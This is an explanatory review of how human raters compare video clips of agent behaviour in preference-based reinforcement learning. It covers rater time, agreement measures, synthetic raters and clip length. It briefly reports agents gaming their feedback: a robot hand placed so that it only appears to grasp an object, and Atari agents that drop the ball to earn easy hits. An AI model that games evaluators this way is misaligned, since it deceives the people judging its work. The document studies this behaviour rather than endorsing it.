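# Rater time, agreement and clip length in human comparisons of agent behaviour

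## What a trajectory comparison is and how its quality is measured

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a simulated robot or a game-playing program, from people's judgements of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each thing the agent does, and the agent learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward. For many tasks nobody knows how to write that rule. Designers have no ready formula for how well a robot has cleaned a table, but most people can watch two attempts and say which went better. In preference-based learning, raters compare two recordings at a time, and a program fits a reward function to their answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to two groups who proposed it independently in 2011.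 The broader term in the survey's title, often shortened to RLHF, also covers other kinds of feedback, such as corrections and numerical scores.

The agent learns about its goal only from the raters' answers, so the time each answer takes and its reliability matter. Both depend on choices that a figure in a results table does not show on its own.

### From two clips to a reward function

A trajectory is the full record of what an agent observed and did in one run. A segment is a short stretch of a trajectory, and a clip is the video of it that a rater watches. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set out the procedure that most later work follows. As the agent acts, it produces trajectories. A program picks pairs of segments from them and sends the clips to a rater to compare. A neural network called the reward model is trained on all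 the answers so far, and it supplies the rewards from which the agent learns. These processes run at the same time, so the agent does not have to wait for the rater. The rater sees only a small sample of the agent's behaviour (less than 1% in the 2017 experiments).

The rater never gives a number. To get from choices to numbers, the reward model needs an assumption about how choices arise, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $S_1$ and $S_2$ for the learned rewards summed over the steps of each segment. The model then predicts that the rater will prefer segment 1 with probability

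$$\hat P(1 \succ 2)=\frac{e^{S_1}}{e^{S_1}+e^{S_2}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(S_1-S_2)}},\qquad S_i=\sum_t \hat r(o^i_t,a^i_t)$$

where $\hat r$ is the learned reward for observation $o$ and action $a$ at step $t$. Only the difference between the sums matters. Equal sums give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Elo ratings in chess turn a gap in points into a chance of winning in much the same way.

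Training looks for the reward function that makes the recorded answers most probable, which amounts to minimising the cross-entropy loss

$$\text{loss}(\hat r)=-\sum_{(1,2,\mu)}\Big[\mu_1\log\hat P(1\succ 2)+\mu_2\log\hat P(2\succ 1)\Big]$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ record the rater's choice. They are 1 and 0 if the rater chose segment 1, and 0 and 1 if the rater chose segment 2. Suppose the model gave segment 1 a 73% chance of being chosen. The comparison adds 0.31 to the loss if the rater chooses segment 1 and 1.31 if the rater chooses segment 2. In the second case, the next round of training adjusts the rewards to reduce that loss.

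The formula adds up rewards without regard to order, so it assumes that raters weigh a stumble in the first half-second exactly as much as one at the end. It also implies that raters almost never err when the gap in reward is wide, although a person can press the wrong key on even the easiest pair. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that any given answer is random. This keeps the predicted probability of either choice at 5% or more and limits how much a single mistake can change the reward model.

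### The four answers

A rater usually has four answers to choose from.

| Answer | Label ($\mu_1$, $\mu_2$) | What training does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Left is better | (1, 0) | Raises the left segment's sum relative to the right's |
| Right is better | (0, 1) | Raises the right segment's sum relative to the left's |
| Tie | (0.5, 0.5) | Pulls the two sums towards each other |
| "Can't tell" | none | Drops the comparison |

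A tie gives the model information, because the loss for a half-and-half label is lowest when the model predicts exactly 50%. However, the Bradley-Terry formula has no separate probability for a tie. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) explicitly sets the probability of "no preference" to zero in its models but still accepts such answers as data. A reward model of this type therefore cannot predict how often raters will call a pair equal, so that rate has to be counted from their answers.

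The instructions determine when a rater should choose "tie" and when "can't tell". Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to click "tie" if both clips looked about the same, and "can't tell" if they did not understand a clip or found it hard to evaluate. Their guide for a task of keeping a pendulum upright said to expect many ties where the pendulum had fallen and many "can't tells" where it had left the screen. For video games, it asked raters to save "can't tell" for true confusion. The distinction matters because a rater who presses "tie" when confused adds a false equality to the training data, and a usable answer is lost, along with the time spent on it, when a rater presses "can't tell" for two equally good clips.

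### Seconds per comparison

The simplest definition of time per comparison is rater time divided by the number of answers, but studies differ in what they count as rater time. In *FARPLS* (2024), a study of robot-arm videos, each participant judged 115 pairs in a session of 90 to 120 minutes, or 47 to 63 seconds a pair. The study also logged labelling time without video loading. By that measure, participants with a plain two-video display averaged 1,350 seconds in total, or about 12 seconds a pair. The rest of the session went on instructions, loading, a questionnaire and an interview. The shorter figure is the right one for comparing displays. Something nearer the longer figure is right for planning a budget, though a working project would skip the interview.

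Preparation takes a fixed amount of time, so it adds less to each comparison in a larger job. The contractors who judged video games for Christiano and colleagues first had to play the game for five minutes, which adds 3 seconds per comparison over 100 comparisons and 0.3 seconds over 1,000. Time measured from the first frame to the answer also includes replays, hesitation and distractions. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, note that one answer may take anywhere from seconds to minutes, so a few long pauses can raise the mean well above the median. Practice shortens the time per comparison. Time per pair fell as the *FARPLS* sessions went on, so a short study will tend to report slower raters than a long one.

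The choice of pairs can also affect how long raters take. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that people often answer faster when their preference is stronger, but adds that raters' own speed and the complexity of the task make response time a noisier signal of preference strength. Two studies with the same clip length and screen could therefore report different times only because one showed pairs that were harder to choose between.

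### Three kinds of agreement

Inter-rater agreement is how often different raters give the same answer to the same pair. Self-consistency is how often one rater gives the same answer when shown the same pair again. Reference match is how often human answers agree with those a program computes from a known reward function. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, make a similar distinction, calling agreement with a gold standard "validity" and agreement with another rater "reliability".

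If one rater judges a walking robot by its speed and another by how upright it stays, they will disagree whenever the faster robot is more stooped, even if each repeats their own answers perfectly. *A Graph Neural Network to Model Disruption in Human-Aware Robot Navigation* (2021) reports a milder case. Four people scored single samples of a robot's movements, rather than comparing samples, and each scored 200 samples twice. On the first of two questions, every rater's self-consistency was classed as "almost perfect", but one pair of raters reached only moderate agreement with each other.

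Raters can also agree with one another and still be wrong. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to hold it. People who judge by that video may well agree with one another and with themselves, but their answers will not match a reference based on the object's position in the simulator. OpenAI addressed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture as a depth cue. Similarly, raters who all press "left" every time without looking score 100% on self-consistency and inter-rater agreement, but match the reference only about half the time.

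The reverse case, a high reference match with poor agreement, arises when researchers pool answers. If fifteen raters each match the reference on 65% of pairs and their errors are independent, any two of them give the same answer on only 54.5% of pairs (0.65² + 0.35²). A single rater whose errors are also independent between viewings repeats their own answer at the same rate. The majority vote of all fifteen nevertheless matches the reference on about 89% of pairs. Individual raters with a high reference match cannot disagree this often. With two possible answers, two raters who each match the reference on 90% of pairs must agree with each other on at least 80%.

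A low reference match may also result from a flaw in the reference. The standard reward functions for several simulated robots penalise large torques, which raters cannot see in a video, so Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty. Knox and colleagues argue that people judge a segment less by its partial return (the sum of rewards within it), which is the usual reference, than by its regret (how far its decisions fall short of the best possible ones). Where no reward function exists, researchers sometimes use their own answers as the reference, so the result is another measure of inter-rater agreement. In language-labelling work by Ziegler and colleagues, cited by Kaufmann and colleagues, paid workers matched the researchers on 38% of items in one task and 46% in another, but the researchers matched each other on only 60% of a small subset.

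Self-consistency depends on the time between viewings. *FARPLS* repeated 10 pairs per person within a session, and participants with the plain display gave the same answer 79% of the time. With ten repeats, an individual's score moves in steps of ten points, so the group average is more informative than any one person's result. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of written answers again after three days and chose the same side in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The lower figure can't be attributed to the delay because text and video are too different, but remembering the first answer could raise a same-day score.

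### Correcting agreement for chance

Raw percentages flatter raters when one answer dominates. Fleiss' kappa is the usual correction for a fixed number of raters per item. In the notation of Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters*, slightly simplified, let $J$ raters judge each of $I$ clip pairs, let $x_{ic}$ be the number who gave answer $c$ to pair $i$, and let $p_c$ be the share of all answers that were $c$. Then

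$$P_o=\frac{1}{I}\sum_i\sum_c\frac{x_{ic}(x_{ic}-1)}{J(J-1)},\qquad P_e=\sum_c p_c^2,\qquad \kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the observed agreement, which is the share of pairs of raters who gave the same answer on a clip pair, averaged over all clip pairs. If five raters split four to one, 6 of the 10 pairs of raters agree, so the clip pair counts as 0.6, not 0.8. $P_e$ is the agreement expected if raters answered at random in the same proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for agreement below chance.

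In a hypothetical example, two raters judge 200 clip pairs with only "left" and "right" allowed, and they agree on 170, or 85%. If both say "left" on 85 pairs and both say "right" on 85, the answers split evenly. Chance agreement is then 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.70. If instead both say "left" on 165 pairs and both say "right" on only 5, with the same 30 disagreements, "left" makes up 90% of all answers. Chance agreement rises to 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and kappa falls to 0.03 / 0.18, or about 0.17. Kappa is lower because the raters rarely agree on "right", which both chose on only 5 of the 35 pairs where at least one did.

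Shankar and Bangdiwala work through similar cases with Cohen's kappa, a two-rater statistic related to Fleiss' kappa. In their examples, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70 when the answers are balanced and 0.32 when they are lopsided. In a more extreme table, 90% agreement gives −0.05.

Kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when one answer is much more common than the others. Shuffling which clip goes on the left mostly prevents this, because raters should then choose "left" and "right" about equally often, but frequent ties can still cause it. When 80% of answers are ties and the rest split evenly between left and right, 85% raw agreement gives a kappa of only 0.56. A low kappa may therefore reflect near-identical clips as much as careless raters, and a reader needs the raw agreement and the share of each answer to tell which.

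### Synthetic raters

A synthetic rater is a program that answers comparisons using a known reward function. The simplest kind adds up the true rewards in each segment and picks the segment with the larger sum. It gives its answers immediately and costs almost nothing to run. The experimenter can also easily check how well the trained agent does, because the true reward is known.

*B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference-based methods, calls this perfect rater unrealistic and adds errors to it. *RIME* (2024) gives most of these error rules as formulas. An "equal" rater calls a tie when the two sums differ by less than a threshold, and a "skip" rater declines to answer when both sums are low. A "mistake" rater flips the correct answer with a fixed probability, a "myopic" rater gives more weight to the end of the segment, and a "stochastic" rater draws its answers from the Bradley-Terry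 formula. The simulated users in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) make one of these five errors, drawn at random, on each answer.

Such a program can isolate how clip length affects the learner, because a perfect rater sums reward over 500 steps as accurately as over 5. If an agent trained on 50-step segments beats one trained on 10-step segments with the same number of answers, it is because the longer segments made each answer more useful to the reward model, not because of any difference in the raters' skill.

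For the same reason, the experiment can't show how clip length affects human raters. A person may need several seconds to understand a very short clip and may lose track of a long one, while the perfect rater has neither problem. Adding errors does not fix this, because the experimenter decides how they vary with length. The mistake rate is the same for every clip. The stochastic rater is built to improve with length. If one segment is better by 0.1 reward per step, the Bradley-Terry formula makes the rater choose correctly 73% of the time after 10 steps and 99% after 50. The myopic rater does neglect the early part of a long clip, but at a rate the experimenter sets.

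Counting answers also leaves out the time people take to give them. Comparing two clip lengths using equal numbers of answers is fair only if both lengths take equally long to judge. If short clips took 4 seconds each and long ones 12, people could make 900 short comparisons or 300 long ones in an hour, so each long comparison would have to be three times as useful to match the short ones.

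## The 2017 experiments with one- to two-second clips

Christiano and colleagues used both human and synthetic raters in their 2017 experiments. Both judged the same eight simulated robots and seven Atari games, so their labels can be compared directly. The researchers also chose the clip length of one to two seconds that became common practice. They based that choice on experience with human raters, which synthetic raters could not have provided.

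### Instructions and clips

Christiano and colleagues hired contractors who knew neither the tasks nor the learning algorithm. On two robot tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, one of the authors did the rating because time was short. The paper describes the instructions as one or two sentences per task, and some were that brief. For Cheetah, a running robot, raters read only that it should move to the right as fast as possible. For Ant, a four-legged robot, raters were to consider first whether it was standing upright, then the height of its centre, and to use speed to the right as a tie-breaker.

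The contractors also received general rules. They had to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and judge only events they had seen in it. In Atari games they had to disregard how many lives the agent had left and which level it had reached, and to treat a clip that began after the agent's death as average play. These rules suit a reward model that adds up rewards within a segment and has no record of what came before. They also settle cases on which raters might otherwise differ. In Reacher, where a robot arm should stay close to a target, contractors had to prefer an arm that stayed at a middling distance throughout to one that was near for a while and far for a while.

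Robot clips lasted 1.5 seconds, which covered 15 to 60 steps depending on the task. Atari clips lasted 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds. A screenshot in *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) shows the two clips side by side above buttons for the four answers. Raters could also answer with the arrow keys, which the instructions recommended for speed.

### Three to five seconds per answer

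Contractors took an average of 3 to 5 seconds per comparison, which is enough time to see both clips about two or three times if they play simultaneously. The table compares the time this rate implies for each job with the times that Christiano and colleagues reported.

| Job | Comparisons | At 3 seconds each | At 5 seconds each | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One standard robot task | 700 | 35 minutes | 58 minutes | From 30 minutes |
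| One standard Atari game | 5,500 | 4.6 hours | 7.6 hours | Up to 5 hours |
| Robot backflip | 900 | 45 minutes | 75 minutes | Under an hour |
| Cheetah moving on one leg | 800 | 40 minutes | 67 minutes | Under an hour |

The robot figures fit the stated rate of 3 to 5 seconds per comparison. The Atari figure fits only the fast end, since 5,500 answers in five hours is 3.3 seconds each. A footnote in the paper equates 5,000 labels with roughly five hours of work, or 3.6 seconds each. At 5 seconds each, the work would take about half as long again. The introduction mentions feedback of as little as fifteen minutes, which at the stated rate is 180 to 300 comparisons, fewer than in any of the human runs whose size the paper gives.

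The authors rated the last two jobs in the table themselves, so those times come from people who knew the system well. The paper gives the contractors' average time without a median, spread or breakdown by task. It is also unclear whether that average includes interruptions, such as when the server ran out of clips and contractors were instructed to wait a minute and refresh the page.

Christiano and colleagues estimated that the five hours of labour cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, or 0.7 cents per answer. A day of computing for the same experiment cost about $25. OpenAI reports that the backflip agent accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience while a person answered 900 questions in under an hour. The clips in those questions add up to about 45 minutes of footage, or roughly 1% of the agent's experience. Writing a reward function for the backflip by hand took two hours and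 produced a less elegant flip.

### Choosing the clip length

Christiano and colleagues found that with short clips, raters needed a while just to understand the situation. With longer clips, the time per comparison grew roughly in line with clip length. The authors tried to use the shortest clips for which this linear relation held. If $L$ is the clip length in seconds, the relation is

$$t(L)=a+bL\qquad\text{for } L\ge L_0$$

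where $a$ is the fixed time a rater needs to make sense of the scene, $b$ is the extra time for each further second of video, and $L_0$ is the length at which the linear range begins. Below $L_0$, cutting the clip saves little or nothing. Christiano and colleagues put it this way in the conference version of the paper, where they write that going below 1 to 2 seconds did not significantly reduce labelling time in early experiments.

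The formula only restates those remarks in symbols. Christiano and colleagues published no curve or data for it, and no values for $a$, $b$ or $L_0$. They also did not say how many people took part in the early experiments or which clip lengths they tried. The finding is plausible and comes from people who had watched a lot of labelling, but nobody can check it or apply its numbers to another task.

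The relation explains why very short clips waste rater time. If, for illustration, $a$ is 2 seconds and $b$ is 1, a pair of 1.5-second clips takes 3.5 seconds to judge and a pair of 3-second clips takes 5, so doubling the clip length adds only 43% to the judging time.

Whether the longer clip is worth those extra seconds depends on how much more the reward model learns from it. If the value of an answer grew in proportion to clip length, the longest clips would always be best. If it did not grow at all, the shortest would be. Suppose instead that it grows as $L^p$, with $p$ between 0 and 1. The value gained per second of rater time is then highest at

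$$L^*=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{a}{b}$$

provided that this length lies in the linear range. With the invented numbers above and $p$ = 0.5, the best length is 2 seconds. Anything from 1.5 to 3 seconds comes within about 2% of the best result, while 6-second clips are 13% worse. The rule of taking the shortest clip in the linear range therefore sets a sensible minimum and does not by itself find the optimum. The formula also implies that scenes which take longer to understand call for longer clips, because $L^*$ rises with $a$.

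### More help per clip, less per frame

Christiano and colleagues reported that longer clips were significantly more helpful per clip but significantly less helpful per frame. They gave no numbers for this and only a partial explanation, that longer clips of Atari games were often easier to compare because they provide more context than single frames.

Longer clips also help the reward model learn because they are more likely to show a difference between the two agents. In a game where points are rare, two isolated moments will usually both be scoreless, so a synthetic rater marks them as equal. Christiano and colleagues note that using clips instead of individual states kept such ties from making up a large majority of their data.

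However, a rater gives only one answer per pair, regardless of clip length, and that answer constrains only the sum of the rewards in each segment. If a robot stumbles in step 12 of a 25-step segment and loses the comparison, the answer doesn't directly identify step 12 as the cause, and the reward model has to learn that from other comparisons. Neighbouring frames also look similar, so the second half of a clip often repeats information from the first.

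Christiano and colleagues published only one test of clip length in the study. On the robot tasks, they replaced the 1.5-second segments with single steps, the shortest clips possible, and trained on 700 labels, with five runs per task. Performance changed a great deal, and they concluded that matching the original results with single frames would have taken significantly more comparisons. They left out Atari because their reward model for the games needs several consecutive frames as input.

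All of these labels were synthetic, so the test doesn't show how well or how fast people judge still pictures. The only information on speed is a remark in the paper's introduction that comparing short clips is nearly as fast as comparing individual states. The synthetic rater probably judged single steps more accurately than people would, because rewards in several of these tasks depend on velocity, which a program can read directly but a person cannot see in a still frame.

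### Whole trajectories before 2017

Some earlier methods asked for judgements of entire runs instead of short clips. In *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), an agent demonstrated one complete trajectory at a time, and an expert ranked it against the best one so far. The agent chose each demonstration to make the next ranking as useful as possible. After about 15 rankings, it caught up with a method that had started from an expert's own demonstration. The two test problems were driving a car to the top of a hill, in runs of up to 1,000 steps, and managing a simulated 12-month course of cancer treatment. A program played the expert in both, so no human rater had to watch a long demonstration. Akrour and colleagues did foresee the difficulty that a person may like or dislike a trajectory because of a few fragments of it.

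Two years later, in *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014) acknowledged that long demonstrations raise the chance of ranking errors. Their new method needed only two answers to balance a pole, in demonstrations of 3,000 steps, and about 15 to keep a bicycle upright for up to 30,000 steps. To reduce the user's effort, they showed one new demonstration per question, which the user compared from memory with the best earlier one. Here too the researchers mostly simulated the user. They found that the simulated user's error rate depended on what the agent showed, and that the early stage was the most critical because poor demonstrations are hard to tell apart.

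Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli had already proposed showing experts short clips in their 2012 paper *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, arguing that these are easier to assess than whole solutions. Their clips ran for 10 steps on three problems and for 300 steps, or a few seconds of riding, on a bicycle simulator. An automated expert gave the answers, so the experiments did not test whether short clips are easier for people to assess. Both clips in a pair started from the same state. Christiano and colleagues could not arrange that, because they did not assume that they could reset the agent to any state. Their raters might see one clip that started with the robot upright and another that started with it on the ground. Such pairs are harder to interpret, which helps explain why raters were told to judge only what happens in the clip.

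Christiano and colleagues estimated that they had gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as the two studies by Akrour's group, using less than ten times as much human time. In the conference version, they estimated that comparing whole trajectories takes about ten times more human time per data point. At 3 to 5 seconds per short comparison, a long one would take roughly 30 to 50 seconds. This can only be a projection, since the earlier experiments mostly had no human raters to time.

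### Where human labels fell short and where they did better

On the robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient. At the lower end, the agent learned about as much from 700 human labels as from 350 synthetic ones. On most Atari games, 5,500 human labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often did about as well as 3,300 synthetic labels, which is 40% fewer.

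Christiano and colleagues suggested three causes for the Atari shortfall: raters may have made mistakes, different contractors working on the same run may have judged by different standards, and the contractors worked at an uneven pace. Pace matters because the agent keeps changing as it trains. If contractors give most of their answers in one burst, they judge the agent's behaviour at that stage and almost none of its later behaviour. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, they attributed irregular progress to one contractor who departed from the usual schedule.

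They did not measure how much each cause contributed, and they reported no inter-rater agreement, self-consistency or reference match. Each result with human labels comes from a single training run, while the results with synthetic labels are averages of five runs (robots) or three (Atari), so some of the differences could be chance. *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* later directly compared synthetic labels with a crowd's answers on three simulated robot tasks.

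With human labels, the agent never learned to beat the first level of Qbert, a game in which the player hops around a pyramid, changing the colour of its blocks and avoiding enemies. Christiano and colleagues thought that short Qbert clips might be confusing and hard to evaluate, but they did not test longer ones. If they were right, 1.7 seconds was too short for Qbert, though it worked well enough for the other games.

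Human labels worked clearly better than synthetic ones on Ant and Enduro. On Ant, the instruction to prefer a robot that stands upright helped the robot learn to walk. The task's reward function included a similar bonus, but it worked less well. In Enduro, a driving game, an agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, so it seldom receives a reward to learn from. Raters tended to favour any progress towards passing a car, which gave the agent something to improve on before its first successful pass. A conference reviewer of the paper by Christiano and colleagues suspected that people judge a clip partly by the success it seems likely to lead to, and not just by the reward within it. In both tasks the raters helped by departing from the reference reward, so scoring them on agreement with that reward would have counted some of their most useful answers as errors.

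### Label noise in the 2018 Atari experiments

Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers were random but did not measure the rate. In their published comparisons, they removed several other components one by one, but they did not remove this assumption or test other values.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, kept the assumption and wrote it out as

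$$\hat P_e=0.9\,\hat P+0.05$$

Suppose the model gives the chosen clip only a 0.1% chance of winning. This answer adds 6.9 to the loss without the correction. The correction raises the model's probability to 5.1%, so the answer adds 3.0 instead.

Ibarz and colleagues also observed that their human raters made mistakes 5% to 10% of the time. These figures are not directly comparable with the assumed 10%, which is a rate of random answers. A random choice between two clips is right half the time, so 10% random answers would produce only 5% mistakes on obvious pairs, the bottom of the observed range. The observed mistakes probably include some on close pairs, which the Bradley-Terry formula already allows for. Ibarz and colleagues do not explain how they identified mistakes.

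The study covered nine Atari games and combined comparisons with recordings of expert play. All its clips were again 25 steps long. The authors estimated human time at 750 labels an hour, or 4.8 seconds each, close to the slow end of the 2017 range. At that rate, the largest set, 6,800 labels, would take about nine hours.

Ibarz and colleagues tested how mistakes affect learning by having synthetic raters give wrong answers at various rates. Errors of 5% to 10% made little difference in most games but did significant damage in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare. The test used the full set of 6,800 labels, so the loss might not have shown in games where fewer would have been enough. By a standard calculation from information theory, a yes-or-no answer that is wrong 5% of the time carries at most 71% as much information as a perfect one, and one that is wrong 10% of the time carries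 at most 53%. Mistakes at these rates could therefore account for a shortfall like the 40% seen in 2017.

Other differences between human and synthetic raters came from what people chose to reward, not from carelessness. Human labels gave clearly worse results in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, where the impulse to reward progress, which had helped in Enduro, did harm. In Breakout and Pong, raters cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they punished deaths, which the game score does not, and the agent became passive.

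Human labels outperformed synthetic labels only in Beamrider. Their earlier advantage in Enduro disappeared, probably because Ibarz and colleagues used a different learning algorithm. In their comparison without expert recordings, the 2017 algorithm scored 0 in Enduro with 5,500 synthetic labels, while the newer algorithm scored 1,600 with 6,800. How human labels compare with synthetic ones therefore depends partly on the learning algorithm.

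A reviewer for NIPS (2018), the conference that published the paper, doubted that a synthetic rater could fairly represent a person. The reviewer asked whether many pairs of clips had scores as close as 23 and 24 points, which a program can always tell apart but a person might not. Enduro has such pairs because it awards points continuously according to speed, so very similar clips can differ by one point.

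Results from Qbert suggest that a reward model can still work when raters miss such small differences. Ibarz and colleagues compared the learned rewards with the true ones over stretches of 25 steps and of 1,000 steps. Over 25 steps, the rewards from the model trained on human labels did not reflect fine distinctions, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two. Over 1,000 steps, or a little more than a minute of play, they matched the true score well. Results from Hero were similar. However, the 1,000-step stretches were used to check the finished model, and raters never judged clips of that length.

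## Experiments that varied clip length

Christiano and colleagues published one test of clip length, which used only synthetic raters. Later researchers have tried clips of 1 to 200 steps. Some kept the number of answers the same for each length and others kept the total amount of footage the same, and these two methods can favour different lengths. Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which people compared the same agent behaviour at several clip lengths. The closest is a 2016 study in which people judged the picture quality of videos lasting 1.5 to 10 seconds.

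### One to twenty steps in a grid world

Knox and colleagues used three-step segments in the rest of their work and ran one extra experiment to test whether length mattered. The tasks were 30 randomly generated grid worlds, in which an agent moves one cell at a time and picks up small gains and losses until it reaches a cell that ends the run. For each world they made datasets with segments of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 10 and 20 steps. Every segment started in a random cell and continued with random moves.

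Both raters were synthetic. One judged segments by partial return and the other by regret, each with and without random errors. The researchers then trained a reward model on the answers, using the same assumption about how segments are judged as the rater that gave them. They measured the share of worlds in which the learned rewards led to near-optimal behaviour, using datasets of seven sizes from 3 to 3,000 comparisons.

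To test whether length affected performance, they ranked five of the lengths (1, 2, 3, 10 and 20) by performance at each dataset size and calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two rankings agree. Tau is 1 if longer segments always did better, 0 if length made no difference to the order and −1 if shorter segments always did better. Five lengths form ten pairs, so a tau of 0.80 means the longer segments did better in nine of the ten.

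| Rater and reward model | Errors in the answers | Mean tau | p-value | Size of the effect, as the researchers judged it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | No | 0.80 | 0.016 | Large |
| Partial return | Yes | 0.51 | 0.016 | Smaller but visible |
| Regret | No | 0.25 | 0.219 | None |
| Regret | Yes | 0.47 | 0.016 | Minor |

With seven dataset sizes, the lowest p-value this test can produce is 0.016, which requires all seven correlations to point the same way. The identical p-values are therefore little help in judging how much length mattered, and the last column is more useful.

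An example with invented numbers shows why longer segments help so much when raters judge by partial return. Suppose an agent can either accept an immediate loss of 10 or make a two-step detour. The detour is better if it loses 4 per step, for a total of 8, but worse if it loses 6 per step, for a total of 12. A rater who compares single steps by partial return gives the same answers in both cases, because 4 and 6 are both smaller losses than 10. Two-step segments show the total loss, so the rater can tell the cases apart. Knox and colleagues prove that even an error-free partial-return rater can have this problem at any fixed segment length, because a detour can be one step longer than the segment. A regret rater avoids the problem by judging each move according to where it leads.

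Random errors can make short segments more informative here. A rater who follows the Bradley-Terry formula would prefer the detour step 99.8% of the time when its penalty is 4 and 98.2% of the time when its penalty is 6. With enough answers, training the reward model can recover the size of the difference from these rates. This may be why length mattered less for partial return when the answers contained errors.

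How much a longer clip helps the reward model therefore depends on how raters judge. If people judge more by regret than by partial return, as Knox and colleagues conclude from their human data, the large effect in the first row overstates the benefit. But the synthetic regret rater knew the best move in every cell. A person who has watched an unfamiliar robot for half a second doesn't know the best move and may need a longer clip to tell a good move from a bad one.

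Knox and colleagues also expected longer segments to have a drawback, because it is harder to infer which step in a long segment decided the rater's answer. This drawback did not outweigh the benefit in segments of up to 20 steps. Twenty steps is long for a small grid but less than a second and a half of play in the Atari experiments, so the drawback could still outweigh the benefit with longer clips in other tasks.

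### The same number of answers at each length

Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, tested segments of 50, 35 and 1 steps on a simulated running robot. Their method learns from several raters with conflicting goals. This experiment used two synthetic raters, one that preferred fast running and one that preferred a slow, energy-saving gait. Each rater gave 300 answers at each length, and the researchers averaged the results over five training runs.

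Agents trained on shorter segments learned faster at first but stopped improving after about 200,000 steps of practice. Those trained on 50-step segments overtook them and kept improving. The researchers suggest that longer segments give the reward model more context. Choosing the pairs about which the reward model was most uncertain, instead of choosing at random, helped less than using longer segments.

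However, the longer segments also contained far more footage. At 50 steps, 300 comparisons cover 30,000 steps of behaviour, while at 1 step they cover only 600. If the footage had been held at 30,000 steps, a rater comparing single steps could have made 15,000 comparisons instead of 300.

Adikari and colleagues also ran a test with two of the researchers as raters. Each judged 200 pairs of clips in less than 30 minutes, or under 9 seconds a pair. All the clips were 50 steps long, so the test shows that people can judge clips of that length at a practical speed, but not whether they would have done better with shorter or longer ones.

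Longer segments do not always help, even when the number of answers is the same. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) describes a method that learns about a robot's movements from recordings without rewards before using comparisons. On a simulated walking robot, segments of 25 and 200 steps gave similar results in most cases, although the researchers had expected a difference. The earlier learning may already provide some of what a longer segment would add, but the experiment did not test that explanation. It measured how well the trained agent performed, not how accurately people judge segments of either length.

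The segments used in training can also differ in length from the clips that raters judge. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) points out that a rater's answer constrains only a segment's total score, so an algorithm that trains the agent on scores for individual steps may rely on values that the answers never determined. The paper's method scores whole segments during training. In tests where a program supplied the preferences, shortening these segments from 64 steps to 8 lowered the method's success rate. This is a reason to keep training segments long, but it doesn't show that raters should watch longer clips.

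### The same amount of footage at each length

Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) analysed what happens when the amount of footage is fixed, in *SP3O*. Their algorithm improves an agent directly from comparisons, without a reward model. They assume that a rater judges a segment by the rewards within it plus a guess at how well the agent will do afterwards. For instance, if a robot has to reach a goal, the rater prefers a robot that is approaching the goal to one that is moving away, even if both are equally far from it on average.

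Suppose the rater can watch $N$ steps in total before each update of the agent. A pair of segments of length $L$ uses $2L$ steps, so the rater can watch $N/(2L)$ pairs, and doubling the segment length halves that number.

Next, Assmus and colleagues ask how accurately the average score of those segments estimates the agent's true performance. They assume that the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1 and that a reward's weight shrinks by a factor $\gamma$ with each step into the future, so no score can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$. The first term of their bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent scores within a known range is likely to stray from the true mean.

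The second term comes from the rater's guess about the future. If that guess is wrong by at most $\nu$, the error counts in full when $L=1$, because the rater then has nothing else to go on. Each further step shrinks it by the factor $\gamma$, since the guess concerns a more distant future. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the total error satisfies

$$|\hat J-J|\le\frac{\sqrt{L\ln(2/\delta)}}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{N}}+\nu\,\gamma^{L-1}$$

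where $J$ is the true performance and $\hat J$ the estimate. To see the trade-off, take invented values of $\gamma$ = 0.95, $\nu$ = 5, $\delta$ = 0.05 and $N$ = 10,000 steps.

| Segment length in steps | Error from having few samples | Error from misjudging the future | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| 44 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| 80 | 3.4 | 0.1 | 3.5 |

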